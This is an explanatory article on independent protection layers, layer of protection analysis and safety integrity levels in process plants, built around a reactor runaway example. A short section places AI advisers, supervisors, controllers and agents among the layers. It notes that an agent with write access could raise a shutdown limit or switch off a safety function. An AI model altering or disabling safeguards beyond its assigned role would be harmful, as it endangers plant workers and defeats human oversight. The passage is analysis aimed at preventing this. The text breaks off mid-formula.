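# Independent protection layers for autonomous AI agents in industrial control

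## What are independent protection layers, and where could AI sit among them?

An independent protection layer is a safeguard that can stop a hazardous scenario by itself, whatever caused the scenario and whether or not other safeguards work. The term comes from the process industries (chemicals, oil and gas, pharmaceuticals, paper), where plants hold large amounts of material that can burn, explode or poison. Engineers in these industries assume that any controller will sometimes fail, so they surround the process with separate safeguards, all of which must fail at the same time for an accident to happen.

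The safeguards must really be separate. According to the handbook chapter in GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, most accidents are combinations of rare events that people had assumed were independent. Its example is the gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed an estimated 3,000 people; the tank that leaked already held more of the chemical than company rules allowed. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), in its glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, reserves the term for a device, system or action that neither the cause of the scenario nor any other layer can impair. Since an action can qualify, a trained person with a procedure can be a layer. Many useful safeguards do not qualify. For example, if a thermometer sticks at a low reading and the control system cuts the cooling to a reactor as a result, an alarm wired to the same thermometer will not sound.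 That alarm is not an independent protection layer in this scenario, though it may help in others.

### The layers around a reactor

Suppose two liquids react in a stirred vessel and give off heat, which cooling water in a surrounding jacket carries away. If the cooling stops while the feed continues, the contents warm up, which speeds up the reaction and makes it give off heat even faster. Engineers call this a runaway. Unless something interrupts it, the pressure rises until the vessel bursts.

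The innermost layer is the design of the process. *Functional safety* (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2017), the current international standard for safety systems in process plants, puts inherently safe design ahead of every added protection. For the reactor, this could mean features that work without detecting anything or moving, such as a smaller vessel, a feed pipe too narrow to let much unreacted liquid build up, or walls thick enough to withstand the worst pressure.

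The next layer is the basic process control system, the ordinary automation that keeps the plant at its operating targets. It reads the reactor temperature, compares it with the setpoint (the target value) and adjusts the cooling valve to close the gap. Unlike the layers outside it, it acts all the time. In *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety*, Foord, Gulland and colleagues (2004) expect control loop failure to be one of the main causes of the events that the outer layers exist to stop.

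If the temperature drifts past a first limit, an alarm sounds and an operator responds, perhaps by opening a reserve cooling line. Teaching slides from Purdue University list conditions for counting this as a layer: the alarm location is always staffed, the operator has procedures and training for the alarm, and about 20 minutes remain before the hazard arrives. In *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, a talk from the laboratory of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Chambers (2016) adds that a complete layer must include detecting the problem, thinking and acting. Chambers found that claims for operators often cover only detection.

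The safety instrumented system takes over at a second, higher limit. It consists of separate sensors, logic and valves that bring the process to a safe state. Each protective action it performs is called a safety instrumented function. Here, one function closes the feed valve at high temperature. The system then normally holds the valve shut until somebody resets it.

If the pressure still rises, a relief device opens. This is either a spring-loaded valve or a thin disc that bursts at a set pressure, and simple ones need no electricity or software. The next layer is containment, such as a dike, which is a wall around the vessel that holds spilled liquid. The last two layers are emergency response in the plant and then in the surrounding community. The plant response is mainly evacuation, and the community response can include emergency broadcasts.

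*Functional Safety* (2009), the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical reprint of the IEC standard's first edition, sorts these layers into prevention, which makes a hazardous event less frequent, and mitigation, which reduces its consequences. The control system, the alarm response and the feed shutdown prevent the runaway from bursting the reactor. The dike and the evacuation limit the harm once material has escaped. A relief device doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it prevents the burst by releasing material that the plant must then send somewhere harmless. A safety instrumented system can serve either purpose. One of its functions may shut off the feed before anything leaks, while another closes isolation valves after a detector finds flammable vapour inside the dike.

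Protection layers can share equipment and people, although diagrams usually show them as concentric rings. HSE's guidance page *Control systems* notes that control, alarm and shutdown systems may share logic, power and other utilities, and operator displays. At a fuel depot, according to Chambers, the operator works out the free space in a tank, lines up the pipework, watches the tank fill and stops the flow. The same operator also carries out the level checks and alarm responses meant to catch mistakes in that work.

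### Demands, failure probabilities and integrity levels

A scenario begins with an initiating event, which AIChE defines as the minimum combination of failures or errors that starts an incident sequence. For the reactor, one such event is the cooling-water pump stopping.

A demand is an occasion when a safeguard has to act. AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* describes it as "an opportunity to act, and thus, to fail". A safeguard may face fewer demands than there are initiating events. Every pump failure places a demand on the operator who answers the alarm, but the feed shutdown faces a demand only if the operator does not restore cooling in time, and the relief valve only if the shutdown also fails.

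The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a safeguard does not work when the plant needs it. According to the technical report reprinted in IADC Lexicon's *Probability of Failure on Demand*, this includes both the chance that the safeguard is already broken and the chance that the demand itself breaks it. For example, a feed valve may have rusted open months ago, or its stem may snap as it starts to close.

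Hidden faults of the first sort are why plants test equipment that nobody has used. Suppose a safeguard develops dangerous faults at an average rate λ, and technicians test it at intervals of length T and repair whatever they find. A fault can appear at any point in the interval, so on average it goes undiscovered for half the interval. The probability that the safeguard is broken at a random moment is then roughly λT/2, if λT is small. With one dangerous fault per 100 years, that probability is 0.005 if the safeguard is tested once a year and 0.0025 if it is tested twice a year.

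The risk reduction factor is one divided by this probability. A safeguard with a probability of 0.005 has a factor of 200, so on average it fails on one demand in 200. Engineers multiply the factors of independent layers to find their combined risk reduction.

For safety instrumented functions the standard groups these numbers into four bands, the safety integrity levels (SIL).

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
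|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | above 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | above 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | above 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | above 10,000, up to 100,000 |

The feed shutdown, with its factor of 200, falls in SIL 2. High levels are uncommon. On an offshore gas platform that Foord and colleagues call reasonably typical, 281 of 300 functions needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2. They treat a requirement for SIL 3 or 4 as a sign that the plant may rely too heavily on its safety instrumented system and needs redesign.

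These bands apply to functions that face a demand less than about once a year. Foord and colleagues compare them with a car's airbags, which may wait for years, while the steering works continuously. If the steering fails, an accident follows without any further demand, so the standard rates functions of that kind by failures per hour, using a second set of SIL bands. The two scales can give one device two different levels. Foord and colleagues work through the example of a function that fails once in 50 years and protects against two hazards. Against the first, which makes a demand every two weeks, the function reaches only SIL 1. Against the second, which makes a demand once in ten years, it reaches SIL 3, because the fortnightly demands also test the function and no fault stays hidden for long. An integrity level therefore applies to a function protecting against a particular hazard at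 a particular rate of demands, and the same equipment can have a different level in another plant.

### Random and systematic failure

The formula λT/2 assumes random hardware failures, which happen by chance as parts corrode, wear or burn out. Nobody can predict when a given valve will stick, but valves in a large population stick at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can use in the calculation.

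A systematic failure has a definite cause in the specification, design, software or procedures, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Suppose an engineer miscalculates and sets the feed shutdown ten degrees too high. The valve will pass every test because it closes at the set temperature, but in a real runaway it will close too late. A second valve with the same setting will also close too late. Repair won't help because nothing is broken; someone has to change the design. According to the standard's notes, such failures can't be quantified statistically because the events that lead to them cannot easily be predicted. The standard instead sets rules for how people specify, review, test and modify a system, with stricter rules at higher integrity levels. A published SIL is therefore partly a calculated probability and partly a judgement that the engineering was careful enough.

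In practice the careful engineering is often missing. *Functional safety* (Generowicz, 2016) lists failings that recur in accident reports: shutdown systems that did not work properly, uncontrolled modifications, and safeguards that staff had bypassed or never commissioned. Failure-rate tables for valves do not include these failings.

### From ISA S84 to IEC 61511

The concern with systematic failure grew out of an earlier change in technology. In the decades after the Second World War, as Generowicz recounts, safety functions ran on pneumatic, hydraulic or hard-wired circuits simple enough that engineers could work out completely how they would behave under fault. Programmable electronics entered safety functions in the 1970s and brought hidden faults and failure modes that nobody could list in full. HSE issued guidelines for such systems in 1987. In 1996 the Instrument Society of America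 published ISA S84, the American standard for safety instrumented systems. Foord and colleagues trace the concept of layers in today's international standard to ISA S84. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in any industry, followed in 1998.

Chemical companies meanwhile wanted a consistent way to decide how many safeguards were enough. Project teams had sometimes decided "by the loudness or persistence of an individual", according to *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), a book from AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS). The center had sketched a numerical method in its 1993 guidelines, and several companies developed it separately. At a 1997 conference in Atlanta, they compared results and agreed that the method needed a book. The book's method, layer of protection analysis (LOPA), multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probabilities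 of the independent layers and compares the result with a target.

IEC 61511 combined the two lines by adapting IEC 61508 to process plants and including LOPA among its methods for choosing a SIL. The first edition appeared in 2003. The second, published in 2016 and amended in 2017, added requirements on security against deliberate interference, the management of changes and the control system's role as a layer. It is still in force, and its text and amendment are included in *Functional safety* (2026), a set of documents that IEC put on sale in February 2026.

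### Four places for AI

"AI" in a control room can mean a learned controller or an AI agent. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, for example by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), rather than from rules written by an engineer. It typically takes in a fixed list of measurements and outputs a fixed list of numbers, such as valve positions, at regular intervals. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that chooses and carries out sequences of actions through software tools. It might search the plant's records, read a maintenance note, run a simulation and then change a setpoint.

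Learned controllers and agents can fail in different ways. A learned controller connected only to the cooling valve can do no harm beyond putting that valve in the wrong position. If training left it with a bad response to some rare combination of temperature and flow, that is a systematic failure in the sense above, because the same combination will produce the same response again. An agent can take any action that its tools permit, in an order that nobody planned. Many language models also generate text partly at random, so an agent may handle a situation correctly nine times and badly the tenth, even though no hardware has failed.

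Either kind could sit in any of four places in the plant. These places differ in how the AI's output reaches the process and in how a failure would be classified in a layer of protection analysis.

| Place | Example at the reactor | What a failure counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser to operators | Suggests a cause for an alarm and a response | An operator error, either as initiating event or as failed alarm response |
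| Supervisor that changes setpoints | Raises the target temperature to speed up production | An initiating event, carried out by a control system in working order |
| Direct controller | Moves the cooling valve itself | An initiating event, with the loss of the control loop that might have corrected it |
| Part of a safeguard | Estimates the temperature that triggers the feed shutdown | A failure on demand, hidden until a test or a real demand |

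A person stands between an AI adviser and the valves, but an operator with a few minutes to answer an alarm may have no time to check the advice. The AI's judgement then replaces the human judgement for which the layer receives credit. A supervisor still works through the ordinary control loops and within any limits that engineers have set on the setpoints. A direct controller has neither safeguard, so a plant may add a command check, a program that tests each action the AI proposes before it reaches the equipment. If the plant relies on that check to stop a runaway, the check belongs in the fourth row, whether it uses fixed rules or a trained model.

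The row an agent belongs in depends on what it can change, not only on its assigned role. Safety instrumented systems have a maintenance and engineering interface, which by the standard's definition can include programming terminals, calibration devices and bypass devices. An agent assigned to advise on maintenance, but with write access to that interface, could raise the shutdown temperature or switch off the shutdown function. That access makes the agent part of the safeguard for the purposes of the analysis, even if it never operates a valve.

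## How is risk reduction divided among the layers?

A layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how much risk reduction a plant's existing layers provide, and the analyst assigns any shortfall to a safety instrumented function. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate of risk that is valid only if the analyst follows rigid rules about what counts as a cause and what counts as a layer.

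### The reactor example, step by step

A LOPA covers one scenario, which pairs one cause with one consequence. Scenarios usually come from a hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through the plant line by line and asks what would happen if a flow, temperature or pressure left its intended range. In the reactor example, the cause is a failure of the cooling control and the consequence is a burst vessel that kills someone. The figures for this example are illustrative.

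The company first sets a target, the highest frequency it will accept for that consequence. Here it is 2 in a million per year. *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (Beedle, 2020) gives typical targets for a single event of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per year. Many companies choose the strictest value because they misunderstand a figure from Britain's regulator, which calls a risk of death of 1 in a million per year "broadly acceptable". That figure is one worker's total risk from all hazards, but companies use it as the target for each single event. Targets also depend on how many people could die. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Health and Safety Executive, 2009), written with industry after a petrol tank overflowed and exploded at Buncefield in 2005, sets the broadly acceptable threshold at 1 in 100,000 per year for a scenario that kills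 one person and 1 in 10 million per year for one that kills 11 to 50.

The analyst next estimates how often the cause occurs. For the cooling control, the analyst uses a standard figure of 0.1 dangerous failures a year, which is close to the lowest that IEC 61511 lets engineers assume for an ordinary control system. If the cause is a human error, the analyst multiplies the number of times people do the task each year by the chance of a mistake each time. In an example from *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020), staff fill a fuel tank 50 times a year and line up the wrong tank once in 200 attempts, which makes 0.25 errors a year.

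The analyst then credits the existing layers. The alarm with operator response fails with probability 0.1 and the relief device with probability 0.01. Cooling control, alarm response and relief device all fail 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. This frequency is 50 times the target, so the feed shutdown may fail on at most one demand in 50.

| Event | Frequency or probability | Resulting frequency per year |
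|---|---|---|
| Cooling control fails | 0.1 per year | 0.1 |
| Alarm and operator response fail | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Relief device fails | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Feed shutdown fails | 0.02 (the requirement) | 0.000002 |

A probability of 0.02 is a risk reduction factor of 50, which is in the SIL 1 band. The shutdown acts before the relief device in the plant, but the table lists it last because analysts normally decide what the safety instrumented system must do after they have credited everything else. The order of multiplication does not change the product.

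The plant needs a total reduction by a factor of 50,000 to get from 0.1 per year to the target. The alarm supplies a factor of 10, the relief device 100 and the shutdown 50. If one layer is weaker than assumed, another has to make up the difference.

The designers need to specify the shutdown's failure probability of 0.02 as well as its integrity level. A function that fails on 9 demands in 100 is also SIL 1, but it would let the vessel burst four and a half times as often as the target allows. Using the formula λT/2, equipment with one dangerous fault per 100 years would meet the 0.02 figure even if it were tested only every four years.

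### The formula

For one cause, the calculation is

f = F × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × P₁ × P₂ × …

where f is the frequency of the consequence and F is the frequency of the cause. Each PFD is the probability of failure on demand of one layer. Each P is the probability of some other circumstance that the accident requires, such as a spark. To find the requirement for a new safety instrumented function, the analyst works out f without it and divides the target by the result.

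Most accidents have more than one possible cause, so the analyst should calculate f for each and add the results. In Chambers's example, an overflow of the fuel tank has five possible causes, including a stuck level gauge and a wrong calculation of the free space. An analyst who assessed each cause separately would conclude that four need a SIL 1 function and the fifth needs none. With the results added, the permitted failure probability is about 0.0046, which requires a SIL 2 function. In the reactor, a second cause with the same frequency and layers would halve the shutdown's permitted failure probability to 0.01.

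The multiplication also assumes that demands are rare compared with tests. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a layer with a failure probability of 0.01 that is tested once a year and faces ten demands a year. Multiplying gives 0.1 accidents a year. But an accident requires a dangerous fault in the layer, and by λT/2 the layer develops only 0.02 such faults a year. In this case, the analyst should drop the original cause from the formula and start from the layer's own failure rate.

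### Ignition, occupancy and time at risk

The factors P for circumstances after a release are called conditional modifiers. Common ones are the probabilities that a flammable release ignites, that someone is in the danger zone, and that a person there dies. The reactor example sets them all to 1, which assumes that every burst kills someone.

Modifiers can greatly change the result. If half of all releases ignited and somebody stood near the reactor a tenth of the time, the frequency without the shutdown would drop to 5 in a million per year. The plant would then meet its target even if the shutdown failed on four demands in ten, so the shutdown would not need a SIL. Bridges and colleagues often see analysts add modifiers to meet a target that the calculation has missed, and they advise leaving modifiers out. They write that low occupancy figures have normally proved wrong in real accidents,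 because people go to the equipment when something goes wrong. In one incident, two shifts of operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers were at the equipment trying to find the fault.

Beedle objects that leaving modifiers out distorts priorities. A worker lighting a fired heater (a furnace that heats process fluid) always stands beside it and supplies the flame, so the modifiers for someone being present and for ignition are both 1. Giving a remote, rarely visited vessel the same values overstates its risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and money may be spent on the vessel when it would do more good at the heater. Beedle would apply modifiers only after the engineered layers, and would re-examine any analysis in which modifiers supply more than 20 to 30 per cent of the risk reduction.

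Beedle's argument holds for places that people have no reason to visit during the emergency. It doesn't apply to the reactor if the operator responds to the alarm by walking out to open the reserve cooling line. The occupancy should then be 1, which Bridges and colleagues also recommend when someone goes to the area in response to an alarm.

A related factor is time at risk, the fraction of the year in which the cause can do harm. Suppose a batch takes eight hours and loss of cooling can start a runaway only during two of them. An analyst can leave out cooling failures that begin outside those two hours only if someone confirms, before the two hours start, that the cooling works. Otherwise, the cooling may have failed earlier without anyone noticing until the dangerous phase begins. Some plants run a dummy batch to check this.

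### What a safeguard must do to earn credit

The Health and Safety Executive requires a layer to be effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer does its whole job in time, without help from another layer. If a layer is auditable, the plant can use tests and records to show that it still performs as claimed. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, adds two conditions, protection against tampering and formal control of changes.

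These conditions apply to everything the layer needs to work. A relief valve often has hand-operated block valves in its pipework so that technicians can remove it for testing. If someone leaves a block valve closed, the relief valve can't protect anything. In company studies cited by Bridges and colleagues, the relief valves themselves failed with a probability of 0.001 to 0.02, while a block valve was wrongly closed with a probability of 0.01 to 0.04, despite being tagged as sealed open. The committee writing the 2015 CCPS guidelines therefore set the failure probability credited to this arrangement at 0.1 until the plant proves a lower error rate or installs something more reliable, such as interlocks. If the reactor's relief device had ordinary block valves, the feed shutdown would need a failure probability of 0.002, which is SIL 2.

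People have to meet the same conditions. Bridges and colleagues allow any one work group, such as an operating shift, to appear only once in a scenario. They also expect plants to test how operators respond to critical alarms, though most companies they deal with have no programme for this. The Health and Safety Executive gives no significant credit for informal checks, such as field operators glancing at a tank level from time to time, because no procedure requires them and they could lapse without anyone deciding to stop them.

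Most analysts take their credit values from handbooks, especially the CCPS books, or calculate them from databases of component failures. The values change as evidence comes in. An example table in the 2001 book gave a relief valve a failure probability of 0.001, but the committee for the 2015 guidelines concluded from industry data that 0.01 was more likely. The usual 0.1 for human error has a regulatory basis in Britain, where guidance quoted by Beedle rejects generic error probabilities below 0.1 unless the plant has adapted them to local circumstances.

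A handbook value may not fit a particular plant. A relief valve in clean gas is much more reliable than one exposed to acid. Bridges and colleagues regard unvalidated values as a major problem in current practice. They also find staff who believe, based on 20 years of records, that their own equipment is better than the handbook figure, but those records leave out faults that somebody corrected before they caused trouble.

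### Credit for the basic process control system

A basic process control system can also stop accidents, for example by sounding an alarm that an operator answers or by automatically cutting back the feed when the temperature rises. IEC 61511 limits the credit for any such layer to a risk reduction factor of 10. The first edition, reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, required a control system credited with more than that to be built to the standard's requirements for safety systems. Ordinary control systems are seldom built to those requirements, and engineers change their settings and software with less formal review.

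The second edition also limits how many layers the control system can supply in a given scenario. It can supply one if it caused the event and two if something else did. The Safety Critical Systems Handbook's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511* lists this limit among the main changes.

Kenexis illustrates the rule with a fired heater, whose tubes overheat and may burst if the liquid stops flowing through them. The control system regulates the flow, sounds an alarm when the tubes get hot, and can turn the burners down to a minimum when the flow drops. The plant can credit both the alarm and the turndown if a pump outside the control system fails, but only one of them if the flow control itself fails. That one will probably be the alarm, since the turndown uses the same flow sensor as the failed control.

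According to Marszal, two functions that share only a central processor can reach a combined risk reduction factor of 100, but three cannot reach 1,000 because a processor fault would disable all of them at once. A backup processor does not remove this limit, because in most control systems it takes over only when the system detects a fault in the primary. An undetected fault leaves the faulty unit running. The two units also share parts such as firmware and the backplane, the board that connects them.

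In the reactor example, the cooling control is the cause, so if the alarm runs through the control system, it uses up that system's single credit. Engineers could also program that system to reduce the feed at high temperature. This might prevent real accidents, but it would receive no credit in this scenario.

No dedicated standard covered these modest layers until late 2025, when ISA, the society behind the original American standard, published ISA-84.91.03 for instrumented layers outside the safety instrumented system. According to Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03*, plants had relied on such functions without always testing them, documenting them or controlling changes and bypasses.

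### Strict and permissive practice

Companies differ on whether to use the whole allowance. Petro Solutions' *Guidelines for Counting Multiple Functions in One BPCS as IPLs* summarises two approaches from the CCPS book. Under the strict Approach A, the failure of any control loop invalidates every other loop that uses the same logic solver (the processor that runs the control program). The permissive Approach B assumes that the fault is probably in the loop's sensor or valve and that the logic solver still works. Its limits of one and two layers match those in the current standard. The plant must show that the functions have separate sensors and separate valves or other final devices, restrict who can change the program, and have performance data to support the claim. Functions that share an input or output card normally count only once.

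The case for Approach B is that the logic solver rarely causes a loop to fail. *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure*, a conference paper, puts the logic solver's failure rate at least two orders of magnitude below that of the sensor and final element, so it would still be working in 99 out of 100 loop failures. Beedle adds that a complete failure of the control system would probably shut down most of the plant, including the feed that creates the hazard.

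Approach A is easier to apply and harder to get wrong. The Health and Safety Executive warns that working out how independent two functions are when they share a logic solver "is not a trivial task", and recommends crediting only one function if a company cannot support the analysis. Some companies credit only one as a matter of policy.

For the reactor, the choice of approach changes the specification of the shutdown. The base case credits the alarm because the alarm has its own sensor and input card and the operator's reserve cooling line has its own valve. If the alarm runs on the same logic solver as the cooling control, Approach A gives it no credit. The frequency without the shutdown then rises to 0.001 per year, and the shutdown must fail on no more than 1 demand in 500, which is SIL 2.

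Approach B is reasonable for random hardware faults if the failure data are good. The ratio of 99 to 1 does not account for a programming mistake or an unauthorised change that affects both functions, so a plant that relies on Approach B has to rule these out by other means.

### False precision

The main criticism of LOPA comes from its originators. Bridges and colleagues estimate that a typical input could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If every figure in the reactor example were ten times too optimistic, the vessel would burst once in 50 years instead of once in 500,000. The errors are likely to be in the same direction rather than partly cancel, because the same management looks after all the equipment and trains all the operators.

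They compare this with nuclear power, where licensing calculations put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in a million per reactor per year. They count five published meltdowns in roughly 9,000 reactor-years of operation, about 600 times the predicted rate. The comparison is loose because it pools reactors of very different designs. They conclude that a calculated frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year is "meaningless", because mistakes by the people who run and maintain all the layers will add more risk than everything in the formula. The reactor's target is 50 times lower than this threshold.

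Beedle thinks LOPA more often overestimates risk than underestimates it. For a single vessel with a SIL 2 trip, the calculated frequency of a death ranges from 1 in 100,000 to 2.5 in a billion per year, a factor of 4,000, depending on how strictly the analyst treats independence, conditional modifiers and failure rates. Beedle thinks the lower figures may be closer to reality. If so, a company that takes the strict result literally may buy equipment it doesn't need.

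Both papers nevertheless defend the method as a way to compare options. Bridges and colleagues advise engineers to trust its comparison of alternative ways to reduce the risk, but not the numbers themselves. In Beedle's example, the analysis showed that a SIL 2 trip was needed. The team then looked for alternatives and found that a different impeller in the feed pump would keep the pressure too low to rupture the vessel, which removed the scenario.

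This is a good reply when the same errors affect all the options. If the cooling control fails three times as often as assumed, it does so whichever safeguard the plant adds, so the ranking stays the same. The reply is weaker when the options depend on different things. An analysis might credit a second alarm and a second relief device with a risk reduction factor of 10 each, but the same tired operators could miss both the first alarm and the second. An analyst who has not checked for such connections can get the ranking wrong as well as the risk estimate.

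## How is independence defined and checked?

Two layers are independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. If they are independent, an analyst can multiply their failure probabilities to get the chance that both fail. Otherwise, the analyst must multiply the chance that one fails by the chance that the other fails when the first has, which can be as high as 1. The reactor's alarm response fails on one demand in 10 and its feed shutdown on one in 50. Both fail on one demand in 500 if they are independent, but on one in 50 if everything that disables the shutdown also disables the alarm response, which then adds no protection.

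In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes two or more items fail, such as frost that freezes the air lines to two valves. In a cascade, one failure causes the next, as when a burst pipe floods the cabinet that holds the alarm's electronics. In a common-mode failure, items fail in the same way, as when two transmitters both stick at a low reading.

### What has to be separate

Each layer has to be separate from the initiating event and from the other layers credited in the same scenario. Sharing a part with the initiating event is usually worse than sharing one with another layer. If that part's failure caused the event, it has already failed by the time the layer has to act, whereas a part shared only between layers may still be working.

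Guidance to the first edition of IEC 61511, reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, treats a part shared with the initiating event, such as the stuck thermometer in the earlier example, as a separate cause. The analyst multiplies the part's dangerous failure rate by the failure probabilities of the layers that don't use it. Suppose the reactor's cooling control and feed shutdown read the same transmitter, which has one dangerous fault per 100 years. Only the alarm and the relief device protect against that fault, so the fault alone would burst the vessel 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year, five times the target.

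A team can find such connections by making a table with a column for each layer and a row for each thing the layers need. Repeated entries within a row show what the layers share. A note in the current standard, which Kenexis discusses in a podcast, suggests checking processors, input and output modules, relays, field devices, application programs, networks, program databases, engineering tools, operator displays and bypass tools. For the reactor, the table might look like this.

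| | Cooling control | Alarm and operator | Feed shutdown | Relief device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Transmitter 1 | Transmitter 2 | Transmitter 3 | None |
| Logic | Control system | Control system | Safety logic solver | None |
| Final device | Cooling valve | Reserve cooling valve | Feed valve | Valve or disc |
| Power | Site supply | Site supply | Site supply | None |
| Programming tools | Control workstation | Control workstation | Safety workstation | None |
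| Calibration and repair | Instrument team | Instrument team | Instrument team | Mechanical team |
| Person who must act | None | Shift operator | None | None |
| Data behind the settings | Laboratory study | Laboratory study | Laboratory study | Laboratory study |

A repeated entry is sometimes harmless. If a spring closes the feed valve whenever the power fails, a blackout stops the feed, so the shared supply doesn't compromise the shutdown. For safeguards that need power to act, the guidance suggests separate cables and junction boxes.

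The bottom row is easy to leave out because it contains no equipment. If the laboratory study understated how quickly the reaction accelerates, the alarm limit, the shutdown limit and the size of the relief device would all be wrong, even though the layers share no components. If the team includes rows for data, programs and people, the table can therefore show where a shared systematic fault could arise, but not whether one exists. An AI agent that could write to several layers would also need a row.

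### The requirements in IEC 61511

The current edition requires an assessment of dependent failures between the layers, and between the layers and the basic process control system. Such failures must be unlikely enough compared with the reliability the layers are supposed to provide. The assessment may normally be qualitative, and must consider independence, diversity, physical separation and common causes. Kenexis mentions two flow transmitters on separate pipe connections that both clog because they are exposed to the same dirty fluid, and a single switch that bypasses several devices at once. A relief valve can clog for the same reason as a sensor, so even a mechanical layer may share a cause of failure with an electronic one.

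A separate clause requires the safety instrumented system (SIS) to be separate and independent from any control system not built to the standard, "to the extent that the safety integrity of the SIS is not compromised". Kenexis calls this qualification backpedalling because it permits some sharing. Any hardware or program that can harm a safety function must meet that function's safety integrity level (SIL). If it serves several functions, it must meet the highest of their levels. On a fired heater, for example, the safety functions for low fuel pressure, high fuel pressure and low air flow may all close the same fuel valve. If one of these functions is SIL 3, the valve must be suitable for SIL 3.

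The standard permits control and safety functions to share sensors and valves, but this is hard to justify in practice. According to guidance from the Bureau of Indian Standards, a single sensor serving both rarely meets the requirements even at SIL 1, and safety functions at SIL 2 and above normally need their own. A separate safety transmitter may still send a copy of its reading to the control system through an isolator, which keeps faults from travelling back. The control system can then compare the copy with its own sensor's reading and raise an alarm if they disagree, which can reveal some faults before the next test.

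The separate equipment may be identical or of a different type. Two identical transmitters protect against one wearing out, and technicians who know the model make fewer mistakes with it. Transmitters of different designs also offer some protection against a design flaw. According to the guidance, identical equipment is acceptable up to SIL 3 if the plant has considered common causes of failure, but diversity is most beneficial at SIL 3 and 4. Buying from two manufacturers adds little protection if both instruments connect to the process through the same type of pipework.

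### Combined control and safety systems

The cost of separate equipment has led suppliers to bring control and safety systems closer together. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from a British industry group, describes four arrangements. In an air-gapped plant, the two systems have separate processors, networks and engineering workstations, often from different suppliers. An interfaced plant adds a simple data link between them. In an integrated plant, the processors remain separate but share a network and sometimes a workstation. A common architecture runs control and safety in the same logic solver. In 2017, integrated systems were becoming more widespread, but few plants used a common architecture.

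One argument for combining them is that a single supplier has to deal with common causes of failure explicitly, whereas a plant with two suppliers tends to assume that the different design teams have made different mistakes. A single supplier can use different hardware and software in the two halves, and an outside body can certify the result. Some combined architectures also detect more of their own faults.

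Combining the control and safety systems can cause problems after the purchase. One team may program, modify and maintain both systems and repeat the same mistake in each. Engineers change control programs far more often than safety programs, and in a shared processor any change could disturb the safety function. A shared network or workstation may also let an intruder reach both systems. Kenexis sees virtually no reason to combine them, because the plant would have to treat its whole control system as a safety system. Operators would then need formal approval and paperwork to change a setpoint.

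That last objection is strongest when nothing inside the shared equipment keeps the two functions apart. Certified products do have internal barriers, but the certificate doesn't cover the program that a plant later writes for the product. The 61508 Association therefore recommends separate documents and test procedures for the two functions, and preferably separate engineers. A plant that chooses a common architecture needs less hardware but has to rely on disciplined work to keep the functions separate, which is harder to inspect. An integrated system with separate processors and teams keeps more of the protection than a common architecture does.

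### Fault trees and the shared transmitter

A table identifies a shared part but doesn't show how much it matters. To estimate that, the analyst can draw a fault tree, which starts from the accident and works down to the failures that could cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all occur, and an OR gate joins failures of which one is enough. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls in the Application* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) gives the example of a control loop whose sensor, logic and valve have 3.5, 1.5 and 5 dangerous failures per million hours. The failure of any one component disables the loop, so an OR gate adds the rates to give 10 per million hours, or about one failure in 11 years. Some companies had claimed the low failure rate of a single component for the whole loop.

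In the reactor, suppose that a designer saves money by connecting the alarm and the feed shutdown to one transmitter. The transmitter contributes 0.005 to each layer's failure probability. The rest of the alarm layer, mainly the operator, fails with a probability of about 0.095, and the rest of the shutdown with about 0.015. Both layers fail if the transmitter fails or if both of the remaining parts fail:

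0.005 + 0.095 × 0.015 ≈ 0.0064

With separate transmitters, the figure was 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. The vessel now bursts 0.1 × 0.0064 × 0.01 times a year, or 6.4 times per million years, which is more than three times the target.

Software can list the minimal cut sets of the fault tree. Each is a combination of failures that together cause the accident, but would not if any one of them were removed.

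| Minimal cut set | Frequency per year |
|---|---|
| Cooling control, shared transmitter, relief device | 5.0 in a million |
| Cooling control, rest of alarm layer, rest of shutdown, relief device | 1.4 in a million |

The list also shows which changes would help. The set containing the transmitter exceeds the target on its own, so improving the operators' training or the feed valve would not be enough. The plant would have to install a second transmitter or test the shared one much more often. By the formula λT/2, a transmitter with one dangerous fault per 100 years would need a test roughly every six weeks instead of once a year.

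The tree contains only what the analyst puts into it, so an analyst who drew the shared transmitter as two separate boxes would get 0.002 again. An analyst who suspects a shared systematic fault, such as a wrong temperature limit, can add it to the tree, but there is seldom data to estimate its probability.

### The beta factor

Two separate transmitters can still fail together. The same residue may coat both, or a technician may calibrate both against a faulty reference thermometer. The beta-factor model accounts for such causes without listing them, by assuming that a fixed fraction β of each transmitter's dangerous failures affects both at once. If each has a dangerous failure rate λ, both fail together at a rate βλ, and each fails on its own at a rate (1 − β)λ.

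Suppose that either of two identical items is enough to do the job and that technicians test both at the same time, at intervals T. The probability that neither works is then roughly

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

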